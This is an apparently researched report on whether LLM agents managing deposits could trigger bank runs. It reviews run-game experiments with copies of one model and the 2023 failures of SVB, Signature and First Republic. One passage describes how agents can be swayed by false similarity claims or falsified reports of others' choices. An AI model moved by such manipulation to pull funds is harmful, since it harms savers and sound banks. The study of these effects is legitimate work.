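The result for private signals may be partly due to the prompt, which described the errors as a textbook on global games would, giving their distribution and stating that they were independent. Some of the LLMs named the theory in their reasoning. A saver's agent would get no such description. Anand and colleagues also tried telling the story of the fund in plain language, but only in the version where everyone knows θ. They expect LLMs to disagree more if a prompt gives them private signals without explaining how the signals work.

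When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of a fund and called the choices "Action A" and "Action B", fewer LLMs chose the action that stood for redeeming. They suspect that preference training makes LLMs more cautious and that mentioning money triggers this caution.

The experiment suggests that copies of one model need not all leave together, but partial redemptions still do damage. At θ = 0.6, for example, an investor who stays gets 1.07 instead of 1.20 if 15 others leave. The copies were also not independent, since they all acted alike outside the middle range, and the whole group's behavior shifted when every copy received the same change of wording.

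### A bank with 15 depositors

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) presents a run game with repeated decisions, part of a test framework called FRAIL. Fifteen LLM depositors together have 15 units in a bank that holds 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets. A depositor who withdraws gets 1 for each unit deposited, while one who stays through all 12 rounds gets 1.114 if the bank survives. The long-term assets return 1.131 per unit at the end but only 0.85 if the bank has to sell them early.

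The bank fails if it can't pay a withdrawal, or if the final value of everything it still holds falls below what it owes. After withdrawals of w units, the second condition is

1.131 × [15.075 − (w − 1.125)/0.85] < 1.114 × (15 − w)

This becomes true once w passes 8.48, or 57% of deposits. A depositor still in the bank at that point recovers about 0.84 per unit. Staying to the end therefore beats leaving if the bank's chance of survival is above about 59%.

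Fu and colleagues tested seven models in September 2026 and ran five trials with each. All the depositors in a trial used the same model, and none were prompted to cause trouble. Each round, the depositors saw the bank's cash, assets and deposits, and the share of deposits withdrawn, as of the end of the previous round. The bank survived in only 8 of 35 trials.

FRAIL also includes a borrower that must keep renewing short-term loans, and this borrower failed in 83% of trials. It has eight creditors, whose loans come due in pairs in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and its first assets pay out only in round 4. If both creditors in the first pair ask for their money, the borrower must sell assets at 0.70 per unit to pay them and immediately becomes insolvent. Of the 29 failures, 26 came before the first assets paid out. In a third game, agents pledged money to a project that refunded them if it didn't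 start, and only 23% of trials failed. Agents that hesitated in this game did no immediate harm to the others.

Some of the bank's failures probably come from the way FRAIL turns reports into actions. Each round, depositors report a probability of leaving, and the software randomly draws whether they stay or leave. A withdrawal is permanent, so small probabilities add up. If every depositor reported 7% in every round, about 58% would be gone after 12 rounds and the bank would fail. In a trial where the bank could ask for commitments, Fu and colleagues quote one Claude depositor that cited the commitments and the absence of withdrawals as evidence of stability and reported only 5%. At that rate, 46% of depositors would still leave over 12 rounds. The agents couldn't allow for this, because the prompt didn't tell them how many rounds there were.

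The agents were clearly also reacting to the bank's decline, because the average reported probability among depositors without a mechanism to commit rose towards 53% as the rounds went on. More cash and higher asset returns didn't help much. The formula above puts the limit in that version at about 11.5 units, but 17 of 20 trials with four of the models still ended in failure. The prompt may have encouraged the agents to react to the decline, because it included a reminder each round that "heavy redemptions in previous rounds may indicate elevated risk."

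### Three ways to commit

Fu and colleagues then gave the agents ways to promise to stay. The software enforced each promise, so agents could not withdraw money they had committed.

In the first version, the bank offered selected depositors a bonus for making a binding promise to stay for a set time, and paid the bonus only if the bank survived. In the second, the bank asked for promises without paying for them, and a depositor could cancel with one round's notice. In the third, depositors formed their own coalition. Members could see who had joined and how much money they had committed, and could vote to announce the total to outsiders. Leaving the coalition took three rounds, and nobody could rejoin.

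The table shows how many of five trials the bank survived.

| Model | No commitments | Paid promises | Unpaid promises | Depositor coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
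| **Failure rate, all models** | **77%** | **46%** | **29%** | **26%** |

For the borrower, the failure rate fell from 83% to 49% with paid promises, 37% with unpaid ones and 43% with a creditor coalition. Coalitions worked best for the bank and unpaid promises worked best for the borrower, though the two methods differed by only one or two trials out of 35. The results for single models are just as uncertain, since a model that fails all five trials could still have a true success rate of up to 43%.

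Paying for promises worked less well because the bank had to treat each bonus as a debt. Under the solvency formula, every 0.1 units of promised bonus lowers the withdrawals the bank can survive by almost 0.5 units. The bank, also an LLM, made few offers, and fewer agents committed early. Across all three games, 30% of participants committed in the first two rounds when promises were paid, compared with 57% for unpaid promises and 60% for coalitions.

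Early commitments protected the bank by limiting withdrawals. If depositors lock in more than 6.52 of the 15 units, no more than 8.48 can leave, and the bank can't become insolvent. Coalition members committed 6.35 units on average in the first round, nearly enough to guarantee the bank's survival at once. The commitments also affected depositors who had not joined a coalition. Their reported probability of leaving stayed near 20%, far below the level without commitments.

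The trials can't separate the effect of the promises from the effect of hearing about them sooner. Agents in the three commitment versions could receive information about promises in the same round, while all other information arrived a round late. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms combine the two effects and leave testing them separately to later work. Telling depositors sooner that others were staying might, by itself, have prevented some of the failures.

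### LLMs as stand-ins for human depositors

Anand and colleagues use LLMs to learn about AI investors, while other researchers use them to imitate people. Kazinnik, who co-wrote *Ex Machina*, had already simulated bank depositors with LLMs in 2023, and Rajan and Ruaño developed the idea into a model of three banks. Two resemble Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, which both failed in 2023, and the third is a safer regional bank.

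Each bank has 50 depositors, played by GPT-4.1 mini. In every round, a depositor sees the bank's finances, an estimate of the bank's probability of default, the last round's withdrawals and recent social media posts by its connections. It then leaves its money in the bank or withdraws all of it, and may write a post. Some depositors have accounts at more than one bank. In the main run of 50 rounds, the first bank failed after losing 30% of its deposits and the second after losing 40%, while the regional bank lost 6% and survived.

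That order matches what happened in 2023, but the model's design produces much of it. Rajan and Ruaño scripted part of the first bank's decline and a rescue attempt at the second. They counted a bank as failed once it had lost a set share of its deposits, and they set that share lowest for the first bank. Their prompt told depositors they were more likely to withdraw if many people had withdrawn in the last round or their contacts were worried. The main result also comes from a single run.

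Some of the reported figures don't fit together. Rajan and Ruaño report that 81.3% of uninsured depositors and 34.5% of insured ones withdrew, but both rates are higher than the 30% total for the first bank. The group rates may include requests that the bank never processed. Rajan and Ruaño also compare their results with global-game theory, which they say predicts that over 99% of depositors would withdraw. But under the rule they state, depositors withdraw if their signal is below 0.251, and they put the bank's strength at 0.93, so almost nobody would withdraw.

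Their wider search covered 245 combinations of settings, with 20 random starts each, and looked at how trouble spreads from the first bank to the second. The second bank failed in 20% of runs with only shared customers, in 65% when the researchers added social networks within each bank, and in 85% when news of the first bank's distress could also spread. Rajan and Ruaño describe a tipping point in how strongly such news spreads, below which the second bank usually survives. The location of that point is doubtful, because the second bank failed in 65% of runs even when no news could spread.

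They found the same patterns when they replaced the LLMs with a simple formula for fear, so the simulation is evidence more about networks of depositors than about LLMs. In a smaller test that bears more directly on AI agents, Rajan and Ruaño gave the LLM the choices from a laboratory experiment in which people had picked one of two banks and then decided whether to withdraw. Like the people, the LLM moved towards the safer bank as the other became more fragile, but its choices varied less than theirs.

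### Could likeness help agents stay?

None of these prompts told the agents that they were dealing with copies of themselves. If they knew, they might reason that the others will probably make the same decision they do, and that it is better for everyone to stay.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. The researchers gave each of nine LLMs a figure, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the other agent's way of making decisions was to its own.

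Six of the nine models always defected at 0%, always cooperated at 100%, and made the full switch between 60% and 80%. Many of them treated the percentage as the chance that the other agent would copy their choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. If that chance is s, cooperating yields 2s on average and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and not at all at 100%, and the older GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout.

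Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. The reasoning is easier to accept in a run game, since staying is already the best choice for anyone who expects enough others to stay. For the fund in *Ex Machina* at θ = 0.55, an agent does better by staying if each of the other investors copies its choice with a probability above about 55% and otherwise redeems. Agents certain they were exact copies would stay whenever θ was above 0.5, and the fund would have no panic redemptions.

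The evidence for this is weaker in games that look more like a run. Kundu and colleagues also tried a stag hunt, in which two hunters get the most if both hunt the stag, but each can get a smaller, certain reward by hunting a hare. Staying in a bank is like hunting the stag. Most models chose the stag without being told anything about similarity, so a high similarity score made little difference, but a low score made them more likely to choose the hare. Spreading savers across different models could therefore have a drawback if their agents knew about the differences and trusted one another less as a result.

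Cooperation was also harder in larger groups, and a bank run involves far more people than the three-player game that tested this. Each player in the game could contribute to a common pot, and only Gemini cooperated at high rates once similarity reached 60%. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped contributing altogether.

Agents might also trust a meaningless similarity score. When Kundu and colleagues told agents that the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. A false claim of similarity could persuade agents to keep their deposits in a bank when others are about to withdraw.

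*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) studies false information in a repeated stag hunt. Groups of up to five copies of one LLM spoke in turn, and each could read the earlier reports. In the main version, the hunt succeeded if at least three of five agents chose the stag. The software secretly reversed some agents' choices, both in the public record and in the game itself. With one agent reversed, the hunt succeeded 97% of the time. With four reversed, it succeeded 12% of the time, although the agents' original choices would have been enough for success in 78% of rounds. The reversals therefore directly caused most of the drop. The remaining agents also became less willing to choose the stag, and their choices tended to match the reports they could see, including false ones.

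### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once, and each difference could change how often agents leave.

| | Anand and colleagues | Fu and colleagues, bank | Rajan and Ruaño | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per LLM agent | 1 | Up to 12 | Up to 50 | Up to 4 |
| What agents see of the others | Nothing | Withdrawals in earlier rounds | Last round's withdrawals, posts | All earlier reports |
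| Can an agent that leaves return? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Models | DeepSeek R1 | Seven, one per trial | GPT-4.1 mini | Seven, one per group |

When exit is permanent, repetition alone makes failure more likely. A FRAIL depositor has 12 chances to leave, compared with one in a single-decision game. Agents in Liu and colleagues' stag hunt also decide repeatedly, but an agent that plays safe in one round can cooperate in the next, so one safe choice does less lasting harm.

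Feedback adds to this. The investors in *Ex Machina* can't react to redemptions because they all decide at once. In FRAIL, after a few early withdrawals, depositors see a weaker bank and a positive withdrawal rate in the next round, and their prompt presents heavy withdrawals as a possible warning. The one-round delay can make this worse, because several depositors may leave in response to the same outdated figure before any of them sees that the others have left.

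The payoffs also suggest that the two main studies are more consistent than their headline results imply. A FRAIL depositor who stays gains 11.4% if the bank survives. An investor in *Ex Machina* would gain the same if θ were 0.557 and nobody redeemed. This value of θ is in the middle range, where the copies of DeepSeek disagreed, and slightly below the threshold of 0.572 at which, in theory, investors with private signals start redeeming. The comparison is rough because the possible losses differ, but the FRAIL results don't contradict the finding that LLMs stay when staying is clearly better. The studies also measure different things. On average, 54% of deposits left the FRAIL bank, which is close to the 16 of 30 investors who redeemed at θ = 0.55 in *Ex Machina*. Withdrawals of that size are near the point at which the FRAIL bank fails, whereas the fund in *Ex Machina* can pay all 30 active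 investors and still have assets left.

The choice of model affects the outcome, but not in a way that allows models to be ranked by safety. DeepSeek's depositors saved the bank in every trial, while its creditors let the borrower fail in every trial without commitments. Claude's depositors lost the bank in every trial, but its creditors saved the borrower in three trials out of five.

Every trial in the run games described here uses copies of one model, so none of the games varies how similar the agents are while keeping their information the same. FRAIL's figures suggest that a mixed group might do better. If DeepSeek agents held half the deposits and GPT agents held the other half, the GPT agents could withdraw at most 7.5 units, less than the 8.48 that the bank can survive. The bank would be safe as long as the DeepSeek agents stayed, but they might not stay after seeing half the deposits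 withdrawn.

The studies don't isolate the effect of the public signal either. Anand and colleagues compared exact common knowledge of θ with private signals, but they never gave investors both a private signal and a noisy public one, so the prediction that a more precise public signal makes runs depend more on the news is untested with AI agents. Testing both parts of the worry would require at least four versions of the same game. The agents would be either copies of one model or a mixture of models, and each group would play once with one shared report about the bank and once with a separate report for every agent. The test would also need human players in the same game, because neither *Ex Machina* nor FRAIL shows how often people would have left.

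## The US bank runs of 2023

The run games had no human players, but in March 2023 people ran on real banks in the United States. Payment records, official reviews and millions of social media posts document much of what they did. Although AI agents did not drive these runs, many customers of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took advice from the same small group of investors. This makes the SVB run the closest observed case of many accounts guided by few advisers.

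### Three failures in two months

SVB served technology and life-science companies and the venture capital funds that backed them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, according to the Richmond Fed's *Bank Failures*, and held many long-term bonds. Those bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. A ten-year bond bought for $100 that pays 1.5% a year sells for about $80 once similar new bonds pay 4%. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC, 2024), which insures US bank deposits up to $250,000, reports that by the end of 2022 SVB's losses on bonds it had not yet sold equaled 104% of its tier 1 capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first.

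On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and planned to raise new capital. The next day, customers withdrew $42 billion, as Kitco's *Signature Bank failure due to 'poor management,' US FDIC report says* (2023) reported. That was 25% of the bank's deposits, and customers had asked to withdraw another 62% on March 10, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023). Regulators closed the bank before that money left, which would have brought the two-day loss to 87% of deposits.

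After the failure, a Federal Reserve (2023) review led by Michael Barr found that SVB's board and managers had failed to manage the bank's risks, and that Federal Reserve supervisors had underestimated its weaknesses and done too little about the ones they found. The review covers events only up to March 8, so it explains why SVB was vulnerable but not why depositors left so quickly.

Signature Bank in New York relied on large deposits from private equity and cryptocurrency firms. Its managers were still rejecting examiners' concerns about those deposits at noon on March 10, Kitco reported, and the run began that afternoon. Signature lost 20% of its deposits within hours, and customers had asked to withdraw another 9% on the next business day. New York State closed the bank on March 12. The FDIC inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* reports an estimated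 cost to the insurance fund of $2.4 billion.

First Republic, in San Francisco, did not fail until May. It lost about 14% of its deposits on March 10, 23% on the next business day and 20% over the rest of the run. The FDIC later attributed the failure primarily to "a loss of market and depositor confidence, resulting in a bank run", according to RegReport (2023). Examiners had given the bank the second-best overall rating every year since 2018, and in 2021 they raised its liquidity rating to the best available. A review for the FDIC OIG found that First Republic had been well capitalized by the official measures at every examination. First Republic therefore looks more like the victim of a panic than SVB does, although the FDIC also found that its business model had exposed it to rising interest rates.

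On Sunday, March 12, the Treasury Secretary invoked an emergency exception that let the FDIC protect all deposits at SVB and Signature, including those above the insurance limit, as the GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) describes. The Federal Reserve also set up a new lending program for banks.

### Twenty-two runs in the payment records

Failed banks are a small and unusual sample of the banks that suffer runs, because they exclude those that survive. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) looks for runs at every bank that made enough payments to measure. A depositor who takes a large sum out of one bank has to send it to another, usually through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers. The paper's data include the time, amount, sending bank and receiving bank of every Fedwire transfer, but not the customer's name.

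They compared each bank's daily net flow of money with its own record over the year before March 2023:

z = (net flow that day − average daily net flow) / standard deviation of daily net flows

If a bank's daily net flows average zero with a standard deviation of $20 million, a net outflow of $120 million in one day gives a z of −6. Cipriani and colleagues counted a run when z fell below −5 on any day from March 9 to March 14, a level seen in fewer than 0.2% of daily observations in the preceding year. They left out banks that had already had a day below −5, since large swings might be normal for them. They also removed loans from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to US banks, because an emergency loan arrives as an incoming payment and could hide a run.

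Of the 663 banks active enough to study, 22 suffered runs. Five had runs on Friday, March 10, and 19 on Monday, March 13, with some on both days. Some lost 10% of their assets in a day. Most survived, mainly by borrowing.

The withdrawals came from large depositors. On the days of the runs, the dollar value of payments leaving these banks was about four times its normal level, but the number of payments rose by only about 20%. The researchers also checked the system that handles most payrolls and household transfers and found almost nothing unusual. Their data cover about 60% of that system by value, and its payments can take two days to settle, so the researchers can't rule out that a slower run by households would have followed without the government's announcement.

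*Dissecting Depositor Flight* (FDIC, 2026), a staff study of individual transactions at SVB, Signature and First Republic, found the same pattern. Fully insured retail customers generally did not run before the banks failed. The largest depositors were significantly more likely to run than other uninsured depositors, and those who ran withdrew all or nearly all their money, including from accounts they may have used for daily business.

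SVB and Signature each lost more than half of their deposits between March 7 and March 17, according to American Banker's *FDIC: Big depositors drove run risk in 2023*. First Republic's deposits fell by 36%, or by nearly 54% excluding the $30 billion that eleven large banks deposited there to support it.

Economists offer three main explanations for who ran and when: the banks had weak balance sheets; their depositors were few, large and connected; and public news prompted many depositors to leave at the same time. All three fit SVB, so comparisons between banks are more informative than SVB alone about which mattered most.

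### Weak balance sheets

Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2024), in *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, estimated the market value of US banks' assets after the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate by nearly 4.5 percentage points in a year. They found that the assets had lost 10% of their value on average, or about $2 trillion in total. An earlier version of the paper put the decline at 20% for banks at the fifth percentile.

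The ten-person bank was fragile because it had to sell loans at a discount. But Jiang and colleagues show that a run can be self-fulfilling even when a bank's assets are fully liquid, which matters because many bonds are easy to sell.

In a simplified example, a bank holds bonds that will repay $100 and owes depositors $90, on which it pays no interest. Higher interest rates have cut the bonds' market price to $88. If the depositors stay until the bonds mature, the bank receives $100 and can pay everyone. If they all leave today, the bank is $2 short even if it sells the bonds at their full market price. It can survive withdrawals of up to about $73, or 81% of its deposits, so its θ in the run model is 0.81.

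Insured depositors have little reason to leave, so the outcome depends on the share of deposits that is uninsured. Uninsured depositors can bring down a bank if they hold 94% of its deposits, as at SVB, but if they hold 39%, the bank survives even if they all leave. Jiang and colleagues therefore call uninsured funding critical. About a tenth of banks had larger losses than SVB, but SVB was in the top 1% for reliance on uninsured deposits.

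The payment records partly support this account. The table compares averages for the banks that suffered runs with averages for the other 602 banks in Cipriani and colleagues' final comparison.

| At the end of 2022 | Banks with runs | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured share of deposits | 49% | 39% |
| Cash as a share of assets | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Tier 1 capital as a share of assets | 8.9% | 10.0% |
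| Unrealized losses on bonds held to maturity, as a share of tier 1 capital | 9.9% | 5.3% |
| Share of banks with publicly traded stock | 82% | 37% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in bond losses. That exception doesn't refute Jiang and colleagues, who counted losses on all assets and estimated which banks could suffer a run, whether or not one occurred.

Weak balance sheets only partly explain which banks had runs. Cipriani and colleagues ranked the banks on cash, capital, uninsured deposits and bond losses. Nine of the 22 banks with runs were not in the worst tenth on any of these measures, while 185 of the 602 other banks were in the worst tenth on at least one. The weak banks that avoided runs had no unusual outflows, so their depositors do not seem to have been close to running. With all the balance-sheet measures included, the statistical model estimated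 an average run risk of 10.9% for the banks that had runs and 3.3% for the others.

Cipriani and colleagues call the remaining variation largely a "sun spot outcome". The term means that people coordinate on something unrelated to the bank's condition, as Diamond and Dybvig thought they might. But an unexplained run isn't necessarily a sunspot, because balance sheets don't record who a bank's customers talk to and the payment records don't identify the customers.

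Longer historical records suggest that weak fundamentals matter more for whether a bank fails than for whether it suffers a run. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *What Do Over 3,000 Bank Runs Teach Us About Banking Crises?*, found that poor fundamentals are central to both when runs happen and when they do serious economic damage. The same economists argued on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, that a run alone is rarely a plausible cause of a solvent bank's failure, though it can trigger the failure of a bank that is already insolvent.

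Their evidence includes low recoveries by creditors. The Richmond Fed reports that creditors of national banks that failed before deposit insurance existed recovered an average of 75 cents on the dollar, and even less at banks that had lost many deposits before failing. Low recoveries suggest that the banks were insolvent, but closing a bank can itself destroy value, so some of them may have been sound before the run.

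Most of the banks that suffered runs in March 2023 survived, which bears on the claim that AI agents would bring down banks that could have survived. By the second quarter, these banks' deposit rates had risen about 0.43 percentage points more since before the runs than other banks' rates had. In a June 2026 revision, Cipriani and colleagues add that the survivors eventually replaced the uninsured deposits they had lost with insured ones at higher rates. More frequent false alarms could therefore make sound banks less profitable without causing many of them to fail, as long as the banks could still borrow in time.

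### Few depositors, closely connected

Large depositors held much of the money at all three failed banks. According to FDIC study figures reproduced in *Dissecting Depositor Flight*, by the newsletter writer veridelisi, top depositors held 39% of deposits at SVB, 50% at First Republic and 62% at Signature. At Signature, the four largest depositors held about 15%, according to the St. Louis Fed, and the entire run consisted of 1,600 withdrawals averaging $11.6 million.

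When depositors are this large, a few of them can exhaust a bank's cash by withdrawing their money. The banks that suffered runs held cash equal to less than 5% of their deposits on average. At a bank with that share of cash and Signature's customers, the four largest depositors could have demanded more than three times the bank's cash. Each would also have known that the others could withdraw. Cipriani and colleagues found that a bank was more likely to suffer a run if its uninsured deposits were held in fewer accounts, even after controlling for total uninsured deposits.

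A bank with concentrated deposits could still have large depositors who never speak to each other. The St. Louis Fed essay argues that the connection, or at least similarity, among depositors was the most unusual feature of the 2023 failures. SVB's customers shared venture capital backers, who reportedly advised them to withdraw, and the customers used phones and social media to coordinate during the run. SVB also held $3.3 billion from one cryptocurrency company, Circle.

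Customers' line of business linked them at Signature and at Silvergate, a smaller bank that lost 52% of its deposits in late 2022. Both banks ran networks on which cryptocurrency firms could pay each other instantly at any time. These firms were used to moving money quickly, and the collapse of the FTX exchange in November 2022 had probably made them nervous. Each firm could also see when its usual trading partners stopped using the network. A Silvergate official told investors that clients who had traded with each other for years had stopped doing so and pulled their deposits.

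These cases differ in a way that matters for AI agents. SVB's customers had common advisers, while Silvergate's cryptocurrency customers reached similar decisions partly because they faced the same risks and could watch one another. Replacing the advisers might have slowed the run at SVB but would have done little at Silvergate.

The evidence on connections between depositors is weaker than the evidence on balance sheets. It comes from accounts of a few failed banks, and nobody has measured how closely depositors were linked across all 22 banks with runs and the hundreds without. First Republic is also hard to explain by such connections. It lost 57% of its deposits, even though its customers from the technology and venture capital industries don't appear to have shared backers in the way SVB's did.

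### News that everyone saw

The timing of the withdrawals suggests that public news played a part. On March 10, depositors at the other banks with runs withdrew money mainly after the FDIC announced that SVB had failed. The announcement did not change the loans and bonds those banks held. But it showed depositors that regulators would let a large bank fail, and it may have drawn attention to banks with similar problems. Depositors could therefore have withdrawn money because they learned something about their own bank, because they expected other depositors to withdraw, or both.

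Share prices may have worked in the same way. Of the 238 banks with publicly traded stock, 18 suffered runs (7.6%), compared with four of the 386 private banks (1.0%). Cipriani and colleagues estimate that being publicly traded raised the risk of a run by 5 to 6 percentage points, after accounting for size and balance sheets. They also found that banks whose share prices fell more had larger outflows, but only on the days of the runs. This fits Angeletos and Werning's argument that a market price can act as a public signal about a bank. Private banks' customers may also have been less inclined to run for other reasons that would not appear in the data.

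Falling share prices were neither necessary nor sufficient for a run. Only nine of the 30 banks whose shares lost more than 20% suffered a run, and four banks that suffered runs had no share price. Studies that treat a fall in a bank's share price as a sign of a run therefore need to be read with some caution.

*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023), the best-known work on social media and the runs, studied whether banks that people discussed more on Twitter fared worse. Fortune (2023) reports that it used about 5.4 million tweets about publicly traded bank stocks, from the start of 2023 to March 14. Because a run itself produces tweets, the study measured how much each bank was discussed before the run began. Banks with high exposure to this discussion lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run period. A June 2023 version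 put the extra loss at 6.6 points for the most exposed third of banks, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

In the August 2025 revision, Cookson and colleagues also found that banks with both high Twitter exposure and the usual weaknesses lost more deposits in the first quarter of 2023. In hourly data from the run, heavy Twitter attention to a bank over the previous four hours predicted further falls in its share price, especially if the bank was already vulnerable.

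Attention to the tweets amplified these risks, particularly when users retweeted posts widely, but negative sentiment did not. This fits the theory of public signals, since a depositor who fears other people's withdrawals may care more about how many of them have seen a post than about its tone. *Social Media Monitoring to Predict Bank Runs* (2026) compared the tone of 160,000 tweets over time and found that sentiment about both SVB and Signature had become significantly more negative before the runs. The two results are compatible because negative posts can precede a run without making it worse.

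SVB's investors seem to have noticed the trouble before the wider public did. In *The economists who studied the tweets that predated the SVB bank run*, Cookson and Schiller (2023) found that tweets with the bank's stock ticker, SIVB, jumped at about 9 a.m. Eastern time on March 9, roughly two and a half hours before more general discussion of the bank began. SVB's depositors also used private messages, which work as public signals within a founders' group chat.

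The government's announcement on Sunday evening that it would guarantee deposits at SVB and Signature did not immediately stop the runs, and 19 banks suffered runs on Monday. Cipriani and colleagues considered whether customers had placed these orders over the weekend, but the money left throughout Monday instead of mostly in the morning. The guarantee covered only the two failed banks, so large depositors elsewhere still had money at risk. Some may also have taken the emergency measures as evidence that the problem was serious.

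The largest banks also reacted to the runs, using private information rather than the news to tell which banks were in trouble. On Friday, payments from the banks with runs to the largest banks rose more than sixfold, so the largest banks could see where the money was coming from. On Monday, the value of their payments to the banks with runs fell by about 30%, while their payments to other banks did not fall.

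### Earlier runs were fast too

Many officials partly blamed digital banking for the speed of the 2023 runs. The St. Louis Fed essay tests this explanation by comparing those runs with the most severe earlier ones since the Great Depression.

| Bank | Start of the run | Share of deposits insured | Share that left | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 10 days |
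| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 16 days |
| Wachovia | September 2008 | 61% | 4.4% | 19 days |
| Silvergate | Late 2022 | 11% | 52% | Possibly 7 days or less |
| SVB | March 9, 2023 | 6% | 25%, with 62% more requested | 1 day |
| Signature | March 10, 2023 | 10% | 20%, with 9% more requested | 1 day |
| First Republic | March 10, 2023 | 32% | 57% | About 7 to 14 days |

The recent runs were clearly faster, but the technology for a fast run already existed in 1984, when depositors ran on Continental. Large companies could order transfers from their own terminals, and by 1977 a bank could wire money through the Federal Reserve in a few minutes. An FDIC official described the run on Continental as a "lightning fast" electronic removal of deposits from around the world. The bank's lobby stayed calm while employees in the wire room watched one withdrawal order after another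 come in. Even in the Great Depression, most of the money that left banks went by wire.

Smartphones and online banking let households and small businesses withdraw their money sooner, perhaps by a few hours or a day or two. But these customers played a limited part in the runs of 1984, 2008 and 2023. The large companies that withdrew most of the money had been able to do so electronically for decades.

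Continental is the most useful comparison because, like SVB, it had very few insured deposits and relied on large corporate customers. But its customers came from many parts of the economy, and it lost an average of about 4% of its funding per business day, whereas SVB lost 25% in one day. The essay concludes that the depositor base was the most unusual feature of the recent failures. A single comparison can't prove this, and these figures compare SVB's worst day with Continental's average. SVB's customers also had social media, which Continental's did not.

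Some evidence points to technology. Cipriani and colleagues cite work by Benmelech, Yang and Zator, who found that banks that had fewer branches and spent more on information technology lost more deposits in early 2023. But digital banks may attract customers who are more likely to leave, in which case the link would partly reflect the kind of depositor rather than the technology itself.

The 2023 runs weaken the case that AI agents would be dangerous just because they can move money faster. A corporate treasurer could already send a wire in minutes, so an agent that sends it in seconds would save little time. More of the delay came from noticing the news, deciding what to do and learning what others would do. An agent that monitors a bank all night and decides without a meeting could shorten those steps.

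### Many accounts, few advisers

The run on SVB roughly illustrates what happens when many depositors rely on a few sources of judgement. In the earlier example of a bank with θ = 0.6, each depositor had an independent 16% chance of leaving by mistake, and the bank never failed. Suppose instead that depositors follow advisers who each guide an equal share of the money and have the same 16% chance of wrongly telling clients to leave.

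With ten independent advisers, at least seven must be wrong for the bank to fail, which happens in about 0.02% of cases. With three advisers, two must be wrong, and the bank fails in 7% of cases. With one adviser, it fails in 16% of cases, the same rate as for agents that shared their whole error. Venture capital investors talk to each other, and ten advisers who do so before advising anyone may count as only two or three independent ones.

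AI models could take the advisers' place, but the comparison is imperfect in several ways. The investors who told companies to leave SVB were not obviously wrong. The bank's bond losses exceeded its tier 1 capital, and a company that stayed risked being unable to pay its staff. SVB is therefore evidence that shared advice can make depositors leave a weak bank very quickly, but not that a shared error can destroy a sound one.

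A founder whose investor warned her about SVB could also guess that the investor's other companies had received the warning and were likely to withdraw their deposits. Savers who use the same AI model, and their agents, may not know that others use it too, so the run on SVB is a poor guide to errors that agents share unknowingly.

People also had discretion that an agent might lack or use differently. Some investors could have urged their companies to stay, and a founder could ignore advice, split the money between banks or call the bank's managers. Nobody compared the advice each depositor received with what the depositor did, so the 2023 data can't show how closely clients followed their advisers. A firm that gives an agent standing authority to move its cash might follow the agent's judgement more closely than SVB's customers followed their advisers' recommendations.

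Bloomberg's editorial *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026) warns that AI tools may soon move depositors' money automatically and that future panics could be even faster. Records from 2023 show that insured households moved little of their money, while uninsured companies moved almost all of theirs, often in a few large transfers. This suggests that one agent managing corporate cash could contribute far more to a run than thousands of agents managing ordinary household accounts.

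## How far AI agents can already move money

An AI agent can add to a run only if it can send money out of an account without waiting for its owner to approve. In late 2026, most AI tools for personal finance could not do this. The main exceptions were a few products that gave an agent a separate pot of money, and an unknown number of agents that logged in to bank accounts with their owners' passwords, against the banks' rules.

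### Advice, fixed rules and agents

In mid-2026, a chatbot could recommend a savings account, but the user usually still had to make the transfer. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her speech *Agents of change* that consumers and merchants mainly used agents for recommendations, while people still carried out the transactions. Shared advice can help start a run, as it did at SVB, but each customer still has to read it, agree with it and act.

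Other software has moved money for decades without a person approving each transaction. A trading algorithm may receive an order to sell 100,000 shares by the end of the day and split it into hundreds of small sales. A company's treasury software may move any cash above $2 million into a money market fund every evening. Both act quickly, but they follow rules that a person wrote, and anyone who reads the rules can usually tell what the software will do in a crisis.

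An autonomous agent gets a broad instruction, such as "keep our cash safe and earn a good return". It decides which news matters and which banks to withdraw money from, so its owner may not know how it will react to a frightening headline. Automated trading is common, but that doesn't show that autonomous agents are widely used.

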